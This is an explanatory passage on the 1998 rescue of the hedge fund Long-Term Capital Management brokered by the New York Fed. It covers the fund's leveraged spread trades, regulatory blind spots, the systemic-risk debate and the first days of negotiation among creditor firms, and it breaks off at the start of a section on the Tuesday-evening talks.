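# The 1998 Long-Term Capital Management rescue brokered by the New York Fed

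## What was Long-Term Capital Management, and how did it come close to failing?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that lost almost 90% of its capital between January and September 1998. Fourteen banks and securities firms that had lent to it or traded with it then put in about $3.6 billion of their own money to prevent its sudden collapse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the branch of the US central bank that deals most directly with Wall Street, had brought the firms together, but it did not lend money or give a guarantee. The rescue is a well-documented case of an authority getting competitors to agree on an expensive joint action without ordering it or paying for it. Governments may one day want the companies that train the most capable AI models to reach similar agreements, but how far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what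 was specific to LTCM.

A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. Its managers are free of the limits that US law sets for mutual funds, so they can borrow as much as lenders will allow, change strategy at will and bet on falling prices. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two federal market regulators), estimated that there were between 2,500 and 3,500 hedge funds in mid-1998. Most were small and borrowed little. LTCM, with more than $125 billion of assets, was nearly four times the size of the next largest.

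John Meriwether, who had run bond trading at the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers, started LTCM in early 1994 and staffed it largely with former Salomon colleagues. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1997, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve Board. The management company was based in Greenwich, Connecticut, and a Cayman Islands partnership called Long-Term Capital Portfolio held the money; people generally use "LTCM" for both. Investors paid high fees, 2% of their capital each year plus a quarter of the profits. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* gives the returns as 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997.

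### A spread trade, step by step

McDonough (1998), then president of the New York Fed, used corporate and government bonds to explain LTCM's basic strategy to Congress. Companies pay more to borrow than the US government does, because companies sometimes default. The gap between the yields on corporate bonds and Treasury bonds (US government debt) is called a spread. When the spread looked wide by recent standards, LTCM would buy corporate bonds and sell Treasuries short, meaning that it borrowed and sold them and would later have to buy them back to return them.

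Suppose, for example, that ten-year corporate bonds yield 7% and ten-year Treasuries yield 6%, and LTCM buys $100 million of the corporate bonds and shorts $100 million of the Treasuries. When a ten-year bond's yield rises by one percentage point, its price falls by roughly 7%. If all interest rates rise by a point, LTCM loses about $7 million on the corporate bonds and gains about $7 million on the Treasuries, so the trade breaks even. LTCM's profit depends on the gap between the two yields. If the gap narrows from 1 point to 0.9, LTCM makes about $0.7 million, and if it widens to 1.1, LTCM loses about as much.

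LTCM ran many variations on this idea across the United States, Europe and Japan. Some trades were almost certain to profit if LTCM could wait. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, gives the example of buying an older two-year Treasury and shorting a newer, nearly identical one. Other trades paired two bonds of the same company, whose prices might take decades to converge. LTCM also made some outright bets on the direction of a market, though it regarded these as a sideline.

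### How LTCM borrowed, and what the borrowing did

LTCM made a tiny profit on each trade. Its managers told an investor in 1996 that they earned 0.67 cents a year on each dollar of assets, according to Fortune's *A House Built On Sand* (1998). But LTCM then owed $30 for every dollar of its own, so its yearly return on its own money was about 20% (30 times 0.67%).

Leverage is the amount of assets held per dollar of the owners' own money, or equity. It multiplies losses exactly as it multiplies gains:

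percentage change in equity = leverage × percentage change in assets

At leverage of 25 to 1, a fund has $4 of equity for every $100 of assets. A 1% fall in the assets costs it $1, a quarter of its equity. At 55 to 1, it has about $1.82 of equity per $100 of assets, and a fall of about 1.8% wipes that out. Losses also raise leverage without any new borrowing, because the debt stays the same. After a 1% fall, the fund that started at 25 to 1 has $99 of assets and $3 of equity, or 33 to 1, and another 1% fall would take a third of its remaining equity. To get back to 25 to 1, it would have to sell $24 of assets, quite possibly into a falling market.

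LTCM borrowed mostly through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, the borrower sells a security to a lender and promises to buy it back, often within days, at a slightly higher price. The difference is the interest. The lender ordinarily advances a little less than the security is worth, say $98 on a $100 bond, and the borrower has to provide the other $2. This initial margin limits how much a fund can borrow. A fund with $1 billion of equity that must post 2% on everything can hold at most $50 billion of bonds. Halving the margin doubles that limit, and a fund that posts no margin has no such limit.

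LTCM often put up none of its own money when it borrowed to finance a position. McDonough told the Federal Open Market Committee (1998), the Federal Reserve body that sets US interest rates, that if LTCM wanted to finance a position of 100, its lenders would lend it 100.

LTCM could also get the same result with swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments tied to prices or interest rates. For example, a bank might agree to pay LTCM whatever $100 million of shares earned over a year, while LTCM agreed to pay the bank any losses on the shares, plus interest on $100 million. Neither side would hand over the $100 million itself, so if the bank required no initial margin, LTCM would take on the full risk of owning the shares without putting down any money.

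LTCM did have to cover losses as they arose. Each side revalued the trades daily, and the losing side posted collateral, usually cash or government bonds, once its loss passed an agreed threshold. These terms were lenient too. GAO found that LTCM had obtained high thresholds and two-way agreements that required its counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) to post collateral when they were losing. Banks usually reserved such agreements for customers with high credit ratings.

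At the end of 1997 LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors (McDonough put the sum at about $2.8 billion), saying it had more capital than it could use well. It did not shrink its positions to match. GAO calculated its year-end leverage as 28 to 1; had LTCM kept the money, the ratio on the same assets would have been about 18 to 1. The fund had run at similarly high leverage in 1995 and 1996, but it had now returned more than a third of its capital eight months before it needed it. Fortune noted that the partners and other insiders kept their full stakes while many outside investors protested at having to leave. The partners, who owned about a third of the remaining capital, evidently expected the good years to continue.

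### Why lenders allowed it

Most of the lenders had rules that should have prevented this, but examiners found after the crisis that the lenders had not applied them. Regulators told GAO of a "halo" effect, in which lenders judged LTCM by its partners' credentials and skipped much of the usual credit analysis. LTCM's trading also brought them good income, rival firms wanted the same business, and several prosperous years had loosened credit standards generally. LTCM supplied balance sheets and income statements but very little information about its holdings. According to LTCM officials, some firms declined to deal with it for that reason.

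Lenders also relied on collateral, which protected them less than they supposed. If a swap has moved $5 million in a bank's favor and the bank holds $5 million of LTCM's Treasuries, the collateral covers the swap's current value. But if LTCM defaults, the bank needs time to sell the Treasuries and replace the swap, and it loses $3 million if prices move against it by that much in the meantime. Initial margin is extra collateral meant to cover this possible further loss, which risk managers call potential future exposure. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that LTCM's counterparties had mostly collected collateral for the current value of their trades but generally not for potential future exposure.

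LTCM and its lenders also used risk models, which estimate statistically how much a portfolio might lose. They had fitted these models to recent price data from calmer markets, so the models gave low odds of very large price moves and of large moves in many markets at once. In October 1994 LTCM sent its investors a table that put the chance of losing 20% or more in a year at 1 in 100 if the fund aimed for a 25% return. The table listed no larger loss. LTCM also maintained that its portfolio was about as risky as an investment in the S&P 500 index of US shares made without borrowed money. The Working Group thought that the lenders had either accepted this or reached similar results with their own models.

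LTCM's most important error was probably overestimating how diversified it was. It held positions in many countries and kinds of security, but nearly all of them were bets that spreads would narrow. In each of these bets, LTCM in effect held something slightly risky or hard to sell and shorted something safe and easy to sell, so a general rush for safety could cause losses on all of them at once.

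Each lender saw only its own trades with LTCM, so none could see the whole of this. The partners were therefore the only real check on the fund's size, and their fees and own stakes both grew with the fund's return on equity.

### What supervisors knew

No federal agency had the job of judging whether LTCM was taking too much risk. US policy left that to the lenders and had agencies supervise the lenders. Days before federal officials went to Greenwich to look at LTCM's books, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that hedge funds "were strongly regulated by those who lend the money."

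Federal Reserve staff visited the major banks in December 1997 to ask about their dealings with hedge funds, and LTCM came up as one of the large ones. The staff talked with management but did not check the banks' actual lending. Richard Spillenkothen, who headed the Fed's supervision division, later told the Federal Open Market Committee that the banks had generally been "saying the right things." Ordinary bank examinations missed LTCM because examiners concentrated on each bank's largest exposures after subtracting collateral, and by that measure LTCM owed each bank very little.

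One agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had the fund's total debts on file, because LTCM traded futures (exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) and had to send it annual accounts. The accounts it received in March 1998 listed about $125 billion of borrowing on $4.7 billion of capital, and derivatives with a face value above $1 trillion. The CFTC did not alert the bank regulators. Its chairwoman, Brooksley Born, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Knew of Hedge Fund's Huge Debts* that by summer the figures were too old to help anyone, and that the law barred her staff from sharing them unless another regulator asked. Officials at other agencies thought a warning in July or August might have prompted them to investigate.

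They might not have found much. The CFTC received more than a thousand such statements a year and checked them for fraud and market manipulation, not for excessive risk. LTCM's ratio of 28 to 1 was also not unusual by itself, since GAO calculated ratios of 34 to 1 for Goldman Sachs and 30 to 1 for Merrill Lynch in 1998. Those firms held less volatile assets, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and had other income to fall back on, but an official would have had to know what LTCM owned to see the difference. GAO concluded that regulators might have missed the danger even with full coordination, because they all used figures net of collateral. Adding up gross exposures across banks and securities firms would have given them a better chance of seeing it.

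The SEC heard of LTCM's troubles in August 1998 and surveyed the big securities firms, which reported no exposure large enough to threaten them. The firms did much of their business with LTCM through affiliates that the SEC had no power to supervise.

### The losses of 1998

LTCM lost about 6% in May and 10% in June. In July Salomon Brothers, where many of the partners had learned these trades, closed its own bond arbitrage group and began selling positions. That widened some of the spreads LTCM was betting on. By July 31 its equity was $4.1 billion, down about 15% since January.

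On August 17 Russia devalued the ruble and declared a moratorium on debt payments. Investors around the world sold whatever seemed risky or hard to trade and bought government bonds of the major economies. This caused losses on both sides of the trade described earlier. Brookings' *Bailing Out the Billion Bettors* reports that the corporate bonds LTCM owned fell in price while the Treasuries it had sold short rose. On August 21 alone LTCM lost $550 million.

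The fund lost 44% in August 1998, leaving it down 52% for the year. In his September 2 letter to investors, *Impact on Net Asset Value of August Market Conditions*, Meriwether (1998) attributed 82% of the August losses to relative-value trades, in which LTCM bet on the price difference between two related securities. Holdings involving Russia were directly responsible for less than a tenth.

Sources disagree on how much equity was left on August 31. Meriwether put it at "over $2.3 billion," and the Working Group and GAO both use $2.3 billion. Fortune reported $2.5 billion, with about $100 billion of debt. The lower figure is better because it fits the August loss of $1.8 billion from $4.1 billion, while Fortune's seems to come from rounding the month's loss to 40%. With $125 billion of assets, equity of $2.3 billion implies leverage of roughly 55 to 1, compared with about 41 to 1 on Fortune's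 numbers. The Working Group's often-repeated "more than 25-to-1" is lower because it divides the August assets by the equity on January 1, before the year's losses.

LTCM had about $1.4 trillion of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, off its balance sheet. These included more than $500 billion of futures, more than $750 billion of swaps, and over $150 billion of options and other privately negotiated contracts. These are face values, which greatly overstate the money at risk. The face value of an interest-rate swap is only the sum used to calculate each side's payments. On a ten-year swap of $100 million, a move of a tenth of a percentage point in rates shifts perhaps $0.7 million from one side to the other. Traders also often exit a swap by signing an opposite one, and both count toward the total even though they cancel out. Merrill Lynch had about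 $3.5 trillion by the same measure. LTCM's total was still enormous for a fund with $2.3 billion of capital, and some of its futures positions exceeded a tenth of all outstanding contracts in their markets.

Meriwether's letter said that spreads were now so wide that the opportunities were among the best LTCM had ever seen, and it invited investors to add money on special terms. His case had some merit, since investors could not withdraw anything before the end of the year and some of the financing was long-term. But the trades might need six months to two years to pay off, while counterparties could demand more collateral every day that prices moved the wrong way. News of the letter spread within days. Lenders who had been flexible became strict, and LTCM's positions were so large that selling them quickly would drive prices further against it.

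The hedge fund managers George Soros and Julian Robertson had already turned down requests for money. On September 15 Meriwether and Mullins told McDonough they needed another $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and two days later they said they had failed to raise it. By Friday, September 18, LTCM's equity was down to $1.5 billion.

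## Why did the New York Fed fear a sudden failure, and was the fear justified?

By Monday, September 21, LTCM was short of cash as well as capital. Many of its counterparties were trying to value its positions at what they might fetch in a forced sale and collect collateral on that basis. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets later concluded that further losses could have pushed LTCM into default as soon as that Wednesday. Officials at the New York Fed got involved because they believed a sudden default would hurt people who had never dealt with LTCM.

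### From a default to dearer credit

If LTCM had missed a payment, its contracts would have let its counterparties, the firms on the other side of its trades, end those trades immediately. Traders call this close-out. LTCM had more than 75 counterparties and about 60,000 trades. A counterparty can legally end a trade in a moment, but it then has collateral to sell or a position to replace.

A firm that had lent LTCM money through a repo would be holding LTCM's bonds, and would sell them to recover its money. A firm that had lent LTCM Treasuries to sell short would be holding cash, and would have to buy replacements. Swaps would have had a similar effect. A bank that had agreed to pay LTCM the return on $100 million of shares would normally have bought the shares itself to cover any gain it owed. Once the swap ended, the bank would no longer need the shares and would sell them.

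In all these cases, the counterparties would sell what LTCM had bet on and buy what it had bet against. That would further widen the spreads LTCM had expected to narrow, and widening spreads had already cost it most of its capital.

McDonough told Congress that close-out would have caused little or no loss if everyone could have done it at existing prices. But many firms would have tried to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions at once, and prices would have moved sharply before most of them finished.

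Lower prices would also have hurt owners of the same securities who had no connection with LTCM. Edwards (1999) pointed out in *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management* that there were many such owners, because banks and other hedge funds had copied LTCM's trades. Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Bankers Trust and Salomon Smith Barney all reported large losses on such trades in the third quarter of 1998. Henry Paulson, then co-chairman of Goldman Sachs, said that the firm's risk model had not allowed enough for copycats. Further losses might have forced some of these firms to sell as well. Edwards also described a chain reaction through derivatives. If LTCM stopped paying on a swap, a bank that had offset it with an opposite swap with someone else would still owe payments on that second swap.

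At some point buyers might have withdrawn because nobody could tell how far prices would fall. McDonough thought that a number of credit and interest-rate markets might stop functioning for a day or more. Investors would then have fled from private debt, spreads would have widened again, and more firms would have had to sell. He thought the most important effect would be on ordinary businesses, which would have had to pay more to borrow. If Treasuries yield 6% and the spread on a company's bonds rises from 1 percentage point to 2, the company pays 8% on new borrowing instead of 7%, which is an extra $10 million a year on $1 billion.

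### Why every creditor would have hurried to sell

Suppose two banks each hold $100 million of the same bond as collateral from LTCM. If both sell slowly, each gets $98 million. If one sells at once and the other waits, the one that sells first gets $99 million and the other gets $90 million. If both sell at once, each gets $94 million.

Each bank is better off selling at once, whatever the other does. It gets $99 million instead of $98 million if the other waits, and $94 million instead of $90 million if the other sells. So both sell at once, and each ends up with $4 million less than if both had waited. Two banks might agree by telephone to wait, but more than 75 firms around the world would have found that much harder, and LTCM's main creditors had not even arranged a meeting among themselves.

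American bankruptcy law usually deals with this problem through an automatic stay. Once a company files for bankruptcy, its creditors cannot seize and sell its assets while a court decides who gets what. But the law made an exception for swaps, repos and similar contracts, so LTCM's counterparties could have ended these contracts and sold the collateral without waiting for a judge. According to Edwards, derivatives counterparties could also have sold any other LTCM assets they controlled, even those unrelated to the contract.

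The exception also protected netting, the right to set debts off against each other. If a bank owed LTCM $30 million on one swap and LTCM owed the bank $50 million on another, the bank could claim the $20 million difference. Without netting, it might have had to pay the $30 million in full and then wait with the other creditors for part of its $50 million.

These rights exist to keep one failure from causing others. A bank whose swap is frozen does not know whether the other side will perform it, so it cannot tell whether it needs a replacement. The Working Group conceded that a simultaneous rush to replace contracts could push prices further in the wrong direction, especially if the failed firm had been large relative to its markets. It still thought that freezing LTCM's contracts could have been worse. Edwards put more weight on the gap in the law. He argued that because no court could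 have stopped the liquidation, the Fed acted much like a bankruptcy trustee, who arranges an orderly settlement for all the creditors. The two positions are compatible. Immediate close-out risked a fire sale and a freeze risked long uncertainty, so creditors had reason to prefer an agreement that kept LTCM out of default.

LTCM's fund was a Cayman Islands partnership, which made the outcome harder to predict. It would probably have sought protection in the courts there, and a Cayman Islands receiver could then have asked an American court to block sales of LTCM's collateral, at least temporarily. The Working Group thought that some counterparties might have sold the collateral anyway and fought the resulting claims later.

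### How much the creditors stood to lose

Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group and had led the visit to LTCM's offices on September 20, described the available estimates to the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29. LTCM had analyzed 12 of its largest trades with its top 17 counterparties, assuming a bad day in each market and losses that grew faster as counterparties liquidated. Fisher did not consider this a "meltdown scenario." Under these assumptions, the counterparties would lose $2.8 billion. Collateral with a net value of somewhat over $1 billion would cover part of that, leaving the 17 firms to absorb roughly $1.5 billion.

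LTCM had hundreds of other trades with the same firms. Fisher and others who looked at the analysis thought that including these could raise the direct loss to between $3 billion and $5 billion. The Working Group later attributed this estimate to LTCM itself, and reported that some firms faced possible losses of $300 million to $500 million each. Fisher's account is more useful because it shows that the range was a rough extrapolation by people who had "eyeballed" a much smaller calculation.

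Much of the uncertainty was about shares. Fisher said outsiders, himself included, had thought of LTCM as mainly a bond fund and were surprised by its huge positions in shares and in the volatility of share prices. Firms that studied the portfolio believed these positions accounted for most of the $3 billion to $5 billion. Patrick Parkinson, a Federal Reserve research official, told the committee that the market for share options had no liquidity at all. A counterparty that lost an option contract with LTCM would therefore have had no reliable price at which to replace it.

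GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) explains that New York Fed officials had no authority over LTCM, did not examine its books and relied on the figures its partners presented. A fund that needs a rescue has some incentive to overstate the cost of its failure. But several creditors sent their own staff to study the positions, and they also found the range plausible.

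These losses would have been painful but bearable. Even $5 billion divided equally among 17 firms is only about $290 million each, and the New York Fed testified that the losses would not have threatened any of the firms with failure. Edwards thought a wholesale liquidation might have endangered the solvency of some major banks and securities firms, but he was also counting what those firms could have lost on their own copies of LTCM's trades, which the estimates did not cover.

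### Why McDonough thought the moment mattered

McDonough was mainly worried about the people LTCM's failure would hurt indirectly. He told Congress that the direct losses were "not our principal concern" and would not have justified the New York Fed's involvement. On September 18 he telephoned the heads of eight to ten large financial firms, and every one of them brought up LTCM without his asking. They talked more about what a failure would do to markets in general than about their own losses. Their opinions were informed, but some of their firms stood to lose money if LTCM failed.

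His argument also depended on timing. If markets had not just been through the shock of August, he said, his judgment "may well have been different." Greenspan similarly told Congress that LTCM's troubles might have had hardly any effect 18 months earlier.

There is good evidence that markets were fragile. Edwards reports that the extra yield on emerging-market debt over comparable Treasuries rose from 6 percentage points in July to about 17 on September 10. The spread between low-rated and high-rated American corporate bonds rose from about 2 points to 5.7. At one point that month, the price of Venezuelan government bonds implied a 99.9% chance of default within two years, which the country's condition hardly justified. The yield on the longest US Treasury bond reached a thirty-year low on September 18. American banks were also tightening their lending, and Greenspan told the Federal Open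 Market Committee that he found the change "quite startling." The Federal Reserve cut interest rates on September 29 and again in October, even though LTCM had by then avoided default.

The first part of the chain is easy to believe because LTCM was already having great trouble reducing its positions, and its counterparties would have been trying to sell much more, much faster, to the same reluctant buyers. It is harder to say whether markets would then have stopped functioning, or for how long. McDonough told the committee that nobody could make a good estimate of the likely damage, and neither he nor Fisher put a probability on it.

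### What bank shares showed

One way to test the fear is to look at what investors did with their own money. Kho, Lee and Stulz (2000), in *U.S. Banks, Crises, and Bailouts*, reasoned that a threat to the whole financial system should lower the value of all banks, including those with no connection to LTCM. They used an event study, which compares the return on a group of shares on an important day with the return one would ordinarily expect. Their model was, in simplified form:

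bank return = a + b × market return + c × change in short-term interest rate + abnormal return

They estimated a, b and c from 319 trading days between January 1998 and April 1999, with a separate abnormal return for each event day. For example, if bank shares usually fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%, a 2% market drop would imply a 2.4% fall in bank shares (leaving aside a and c). If bank shares fell 5% that day, the other 2.6 points would be abnormal.

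Banks did not publish their exposure to LTCM, so Kho and colleagues counted as exposed the four American banks in their index that later attended the rescue meeting at the New York Fed. (The four include Citicorp, though the company that attended was Travelers, its merger partner.) The table gives average abnormal returns. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a move at least that large if the event had no effect.

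| Date in 1998 | News | Four exposed banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Day before the news of LTCM's losses | −3.5% (0.03) | +0.5% (0.51) |
| September 2 | News of LTCM's losses | +0.5% (0.74) | +3.4% (under 0.01) |
| September 3 | Day after | −8.0% (under 0.01) | −0.7% (0.35) |
| September 23 | Rescue agreed that evening | +4.1% (0.01) | 0.0% (1.00) |
| September 24 | First trading day after the agreement | −3.6% (0.03) | −1.0% (0.16) |

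Between August 26 and September 4, the exposed banks' combined market value fell 29%, from $145 billion to $102 billion, while the other banks lost about 9%. Not all of this was due to LTCM. Money was also leaving Brazil in early September, and banks with loans there but no link to LTCM had an abnormal loss of 2.2% on September 3. Kho and colleagues also noted that investors may have been marking the four banks down for holding trades similar to LTCM's.

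They found no significant harm to the other banks, whose shares did better than expected on the day the losses became known. Investors could evidently tell the two groups apart three weeks before the rescue. This is good evidence against one version of the fear, that frightened investors would abandon sound and unsound banks alike. The economist Craig Furfine also found that banks did not ration their overnight lending to LTCM's main creditors.

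The exposed banks' shares fell again when investors learned of the rescue. They had risen by slightly more the day before, but Kho and colleagues attributed that rise to other news, including the Federal Reserve's approval of the Citicorp merger. Shares of the investment banks at the meeting did not rise significantly that day, which supports this reading. Kho and colleagues concluded that the rescue had not benefited the exposed banks' shareholders.

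That may be too strong. A 3.6% fall on roughly $100 billion of shares is about $3.6 billion. The larger participants in the rescue each put in about $300 million, or $1.2 billion for four firms, and received part of the fund in return. The contributions alone probably don't explain the fall, though the estimate is imprecise. Investors may also have learned from the rescue that the banks had been in more danger than anyone had realized, which could have lowered the share prices on the announcement even if the rescue had saved the banks money.

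### What share prices cannot show

Nobody saw how bank shares would have behaved after a default, because LTCM did not default. Before the rescue, share prices could reflect only the expected damage:

expected fall = probability of a disorderly failure × fall if it happens

The study could easily have missed a serious danger that had a low probability. If investors saw a 5% chance of a failure that would take 20% off the value of other banks, those banks' shares should have fallen by 1%. The study would probably have missed a fall that small, because a p-value of 0.16 on a 1.0% decline implies that a one-day move had to exceed about 1.4% to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

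Kho and colleagues acknowledged another weakness of the method for this purpose. An abnormal return excludes the part of a share's movement that reflects the overall market that day. If fear about LTCM was pulling down all shares together, much of the damage to banks would therefore not appear in their abnormal returns. McDonough was mainly worried about such widespread damage, and he expected it to begin in the markets for bonds and other credit, which a study of bank shares does not test directly.

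The results for September 24 are still awkward for the Fed. If investors had been seriously worried about a general collapse, news of the rescue should have lifted the shares of banks that were not paying for it, but those shares did not rise. Investors may never have believed in the danger, or they may have assumed all along that the authorities would step in. Kho and colleagues could not tell which was true. They listed three explanations for their results as a whole: that people exaggerate systemic risk (the risk that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system), that the market underreacted, or that policymakers are cleverer than they get credit for.

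### Would a default have been manageable?

Edwards took the danger seriously but doubted that a rescue was the only answer. The Fed could have let LTCM default and acted as lender of last resort, lending freely to other firms against good collateral at a penalty rate. In 1991 Congress had widened the Fed's power to lend to firms other than banks. The Fed had also supported other companies by lending to banks, after the railroad Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970 and again in the stock market crash of 1987. Such loans would not have made up anyone's losses on LTCM, but a firm that can borrow against its bonds does not have to dump them in a falling market.

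Edwards thought this approach would "probably not" have failed, but that it was almost certainly not the most efficient way to help. If the solvency of large firms had come into question, regulators would have had to choose between relaxing their capital rules and forcing some firms to close or raise new money. The rescue protected all of LTCM's counterparties at once. On this view, a default would not necessarily have led to disaster, but the New York Fed probably chose the more efficient of two workable responses.

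The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999), written for Congress by Mark Jickling, found no consensus among economists on how financial crises spread or even on whether regulators should worry about systemic risk. Some economists see a financial crisis as a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the economy and think prices will settle if left alone. Others blame correctable faults such as poor disclosure. Still others think markets are prone to panic by nature, so almost any event can start a rush to sell. McDonough's vicious cycle of falling confidence and forced sales best fits this last view, which Jickling thought most regulators held in practice.

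The failure of Drexel Burnham Lambert, a very large securities firm, caused no wider damage, but it is only weak evidence that LTCM's failure would have been harmless. Securities firms had traditionally owned assets they could sell easily, as Jickling noted. By the late 1990s, they and the big banks held many derivatives with no ready market. About two dozen dealers handled more than 90% of the world's privately negotiated derivatives and traded heavily with one another.

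Jickling also pointed to a bias among regulators toward too much caution, because hardly anyone notices the small cost it imposes on the whole economy, while being too relaxed puts them on the front page if a major firm fails. Although he was writing about capital rules, the same incentive could have made the New York Fed too ready to believe the worst about LTCM. But McDonough also knew that calling the firms together would put the New York Fed's reputation and his own at risk.

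Laurence Meyer, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, called the decision "a close call" at the September 29 meeting and asked for more study of it. The decision does seem to have been close. If LTCM had defaulted that week, large losses and severe disorder in some markets were likely. Lasting harm to the wider economy was possible, but nobody could measure that risk. McDonough could have waited and lent afterward to whoever needed it, but he told the committee that he preferred intervening to letting LTCM collapse "in the belief that we were good at damage control."

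## How did the New York Fed bring fourteen firms to an agreement within days?

New York Fed officials visited LTCM on Sunday, September 20, and at about 6:00 p.m. on Wednesday, September 23, fourteen firms agreed to rescue it. Most of the firms that paid first heard the plan on Tuesday evening and agreed to it less than 22 hours later, after roughly eight hours of meetings.

Those three days came after LTCM had spent four weeks failing to find the money elsewhere, and the firms then needed five more days to agree on a contract. The failed search helped the Fed because a few of the firms already knew a good deal about LTCM's position by the time the Fed called a meeting.

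### Four weeks of looking for money

LTCM's partners started asking for money on August 23, two days after the fund's $550 million loss. Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle (1998) reported in *How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* that one partner offered the investor Warren Buffett a low price on some of LTCM's bets on company takeovers. Buffett suggested trying a Wall Street firm. Meriwether then asked Merrill Lynch for $300 million to $500 million and George Soros's fund for $500 million, and both said no. On August 27 another partner, Lawrence Hilibrand, flew to Omaha and spent four hours describing the portfolio to Buffett, who replied that he did not invest in other people's funds.

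LTCM's secrecy made the search for money harder. Scholes approached a wealthy family through William Sharpe, another Nobel laureate, who was advising it. Sharpe recalled that they did not know enough to decide whether to invest. A Geneva banker said that LTCM had treated its clients badly for years and that none of those he called wanted to put in more (Lipin, Murray and Schlesinger, 1998, *How a Big Hedge Fund Marketed Its Expertise, Shrouded Its Risks*). LTCM even offered to charge new investors half its usual fees (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998, *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks to Ante*). The search also did some harm, because everyone LTCM asked learned that it was in trouble.

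The last attempt began on September 17, when Meriwether and his senior partners met Jon Corzine, co-chairman of Goldman Sachs. If Goldman could bring in investors with at least $2 billion, LTCM would accept outside supervision and give them half of its management company. Goldman's bankers called possible investors, including the computer maker Michael Dell. Several groups went to Greenwich to read the books, and what they found scared them. Corzine told the New York Fed that Goldman could not put together a rescue anytime soon.

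### Friday to Monday: finding out who was exposed

On Friday, September 18, the heads of Wall Street firms were bringing up LTCM with McDonough unprompted. One securities firm that had been helping LTCM look for investors asked LTCM for permission to show the Fed what it had learned. McDonough did not name the firm, but it was probably Goldman, since Corzine called him that day to say that LTCM was weak and still trying to raise money. LTCM's partners said they would rather explain the situation themselves. McDonough consulted Greenspan and the Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, and on Saturday he agreed that Peter Fisher would take a team to Greenwich.

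McDonough went to London, where he was due to give a speech and hold a press conference. He told the Federal Open Market Committee that there were rumors in New York about several securities firms, and that if he had cancelled the trip, traders might have concluded that one of them was about to fail. Fisher therefore ran the effort in New York until late Tuesday.

Fisher's group on Sunday included his colleague Dino Kos and Gary Gensler, an assistant secretary of the Treasury. LTCM's partners described their funding and their main positions, which were much larger than other traders imagined. The partners also estimated which counterparties had the most at stake. By the time the Fed decided to bring the creditors together, it had a list of about 17 institutions.

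Some of LTCM's counterparties were protecting themselves in ways that made a default more likely. *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* (Haubrich 2007) quotes an article in which Scholes wrote that many firms were withholding collateral they owed LTCM, while others claimed a right to be paid first. Scholes thought LTCM would have had to file for bankruptcy if the Fed had not acted quickly. He had an obvious interest in blaming the creditors, but there is some evidence that the Fed's arrival changed their behavior. Several banks had discussed unwinding their trades with LTCM, and Lipin and colleagues reported that they dropped the idea once the Fed got involved.

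Bear Stearns was a particular danger because it was LTCM's clearing agent, the firm that processed its trades and made sure they were paid for. It said it would stop if LTCM fell below $500 million, and LTCM drew on a loan arranged by Chase Manhattan to stay above that level. Fisher had visited LTCM on Sunday and was already talking to other firms on Monday. The Independent's *Bear Stearns' $500m call triggered LTCM crisis* reported that a demand from Bear Stearns on Tuesday set off the rescue. The demand came too late to have started the Fed's effort, though it may have made the matter more urgent.

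### Tuesday, September 22: three plans in one day

Early on Tuesday morning, Fisher met representatives of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan at the New York Fed. He had chosen them because they knew the most about LTCM's situation and had a strong interest in resolving it. He said the Fed wanted to reduce the risk of a chaotic close-out. The three firms told him they knew of no other rescue in progress, and they discussed what they might do themselves.

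The three firms agreed that the best result would be for some firm or group to take over LTCM or its positions outright. In case nobody did, they set up three working groups. Two went to Greenwich to see whether firms could "lift" LTCM's positions, meaning move them from the fund onto their own books. One of these looked at bonds and other interest-rate trades, and the other looked at shares. The third group stayed in lower Manhattan, at one firm's office, to work on a consortium that would put new capital into LTCM. The three firms also brought in UBS, a large Swiss bank that was both a counterparty of LTCM and a major investor in it. UBS joined all three groups, but nobody from the New York Fed joined any of them.

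The groups reported back by conference call that afternoon. Both Greenwich groups had concluded that lifting the positions was not feasible. McDonough did not give their reasons, but the practical difficulties were clear. LTCM had tens of thousands of trades, and a firm ordinarily cannot transfer a swap without the consent of the firm on the other side. The buyers would also have had to agree on a price for each position when many of LTCM's markets had almost no trading.

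The third group thought a consortium could work. It avoided these problems because the trades would stay where they were, with the same counterparties, and LTCM would simply have more money to cover its losses. Raghavan and Pacelle reported that by Wednesday LTCM had about $600 million of capital and somewhat more than $80 billion of assets. On those figures, a loss of about 0.75% on the assets would have wiped it out. With another $4 billion, the amount that the four firms proposed, it could have survived a loss of almost 6%:

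$0.6 billion ÷ $80 billion = 0.75%

$4.6 billion ÷ $80 billion = 5.75%

Even so, everyone on the call regarded the consortium as a last resort and still hoped a buyer would appear. At about 6:00 p.m. the Fed began calling the heads of more than a dozen other firms to ask them to come in that evening. The four core firms met at the Fed at 7:00 p.m. to review a draft of the terms. They argued over it and revised it until it was ready to show the others. Fed officials were in the room but left the discussion of terms to the firms.

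### Tuesday evening: equal shares

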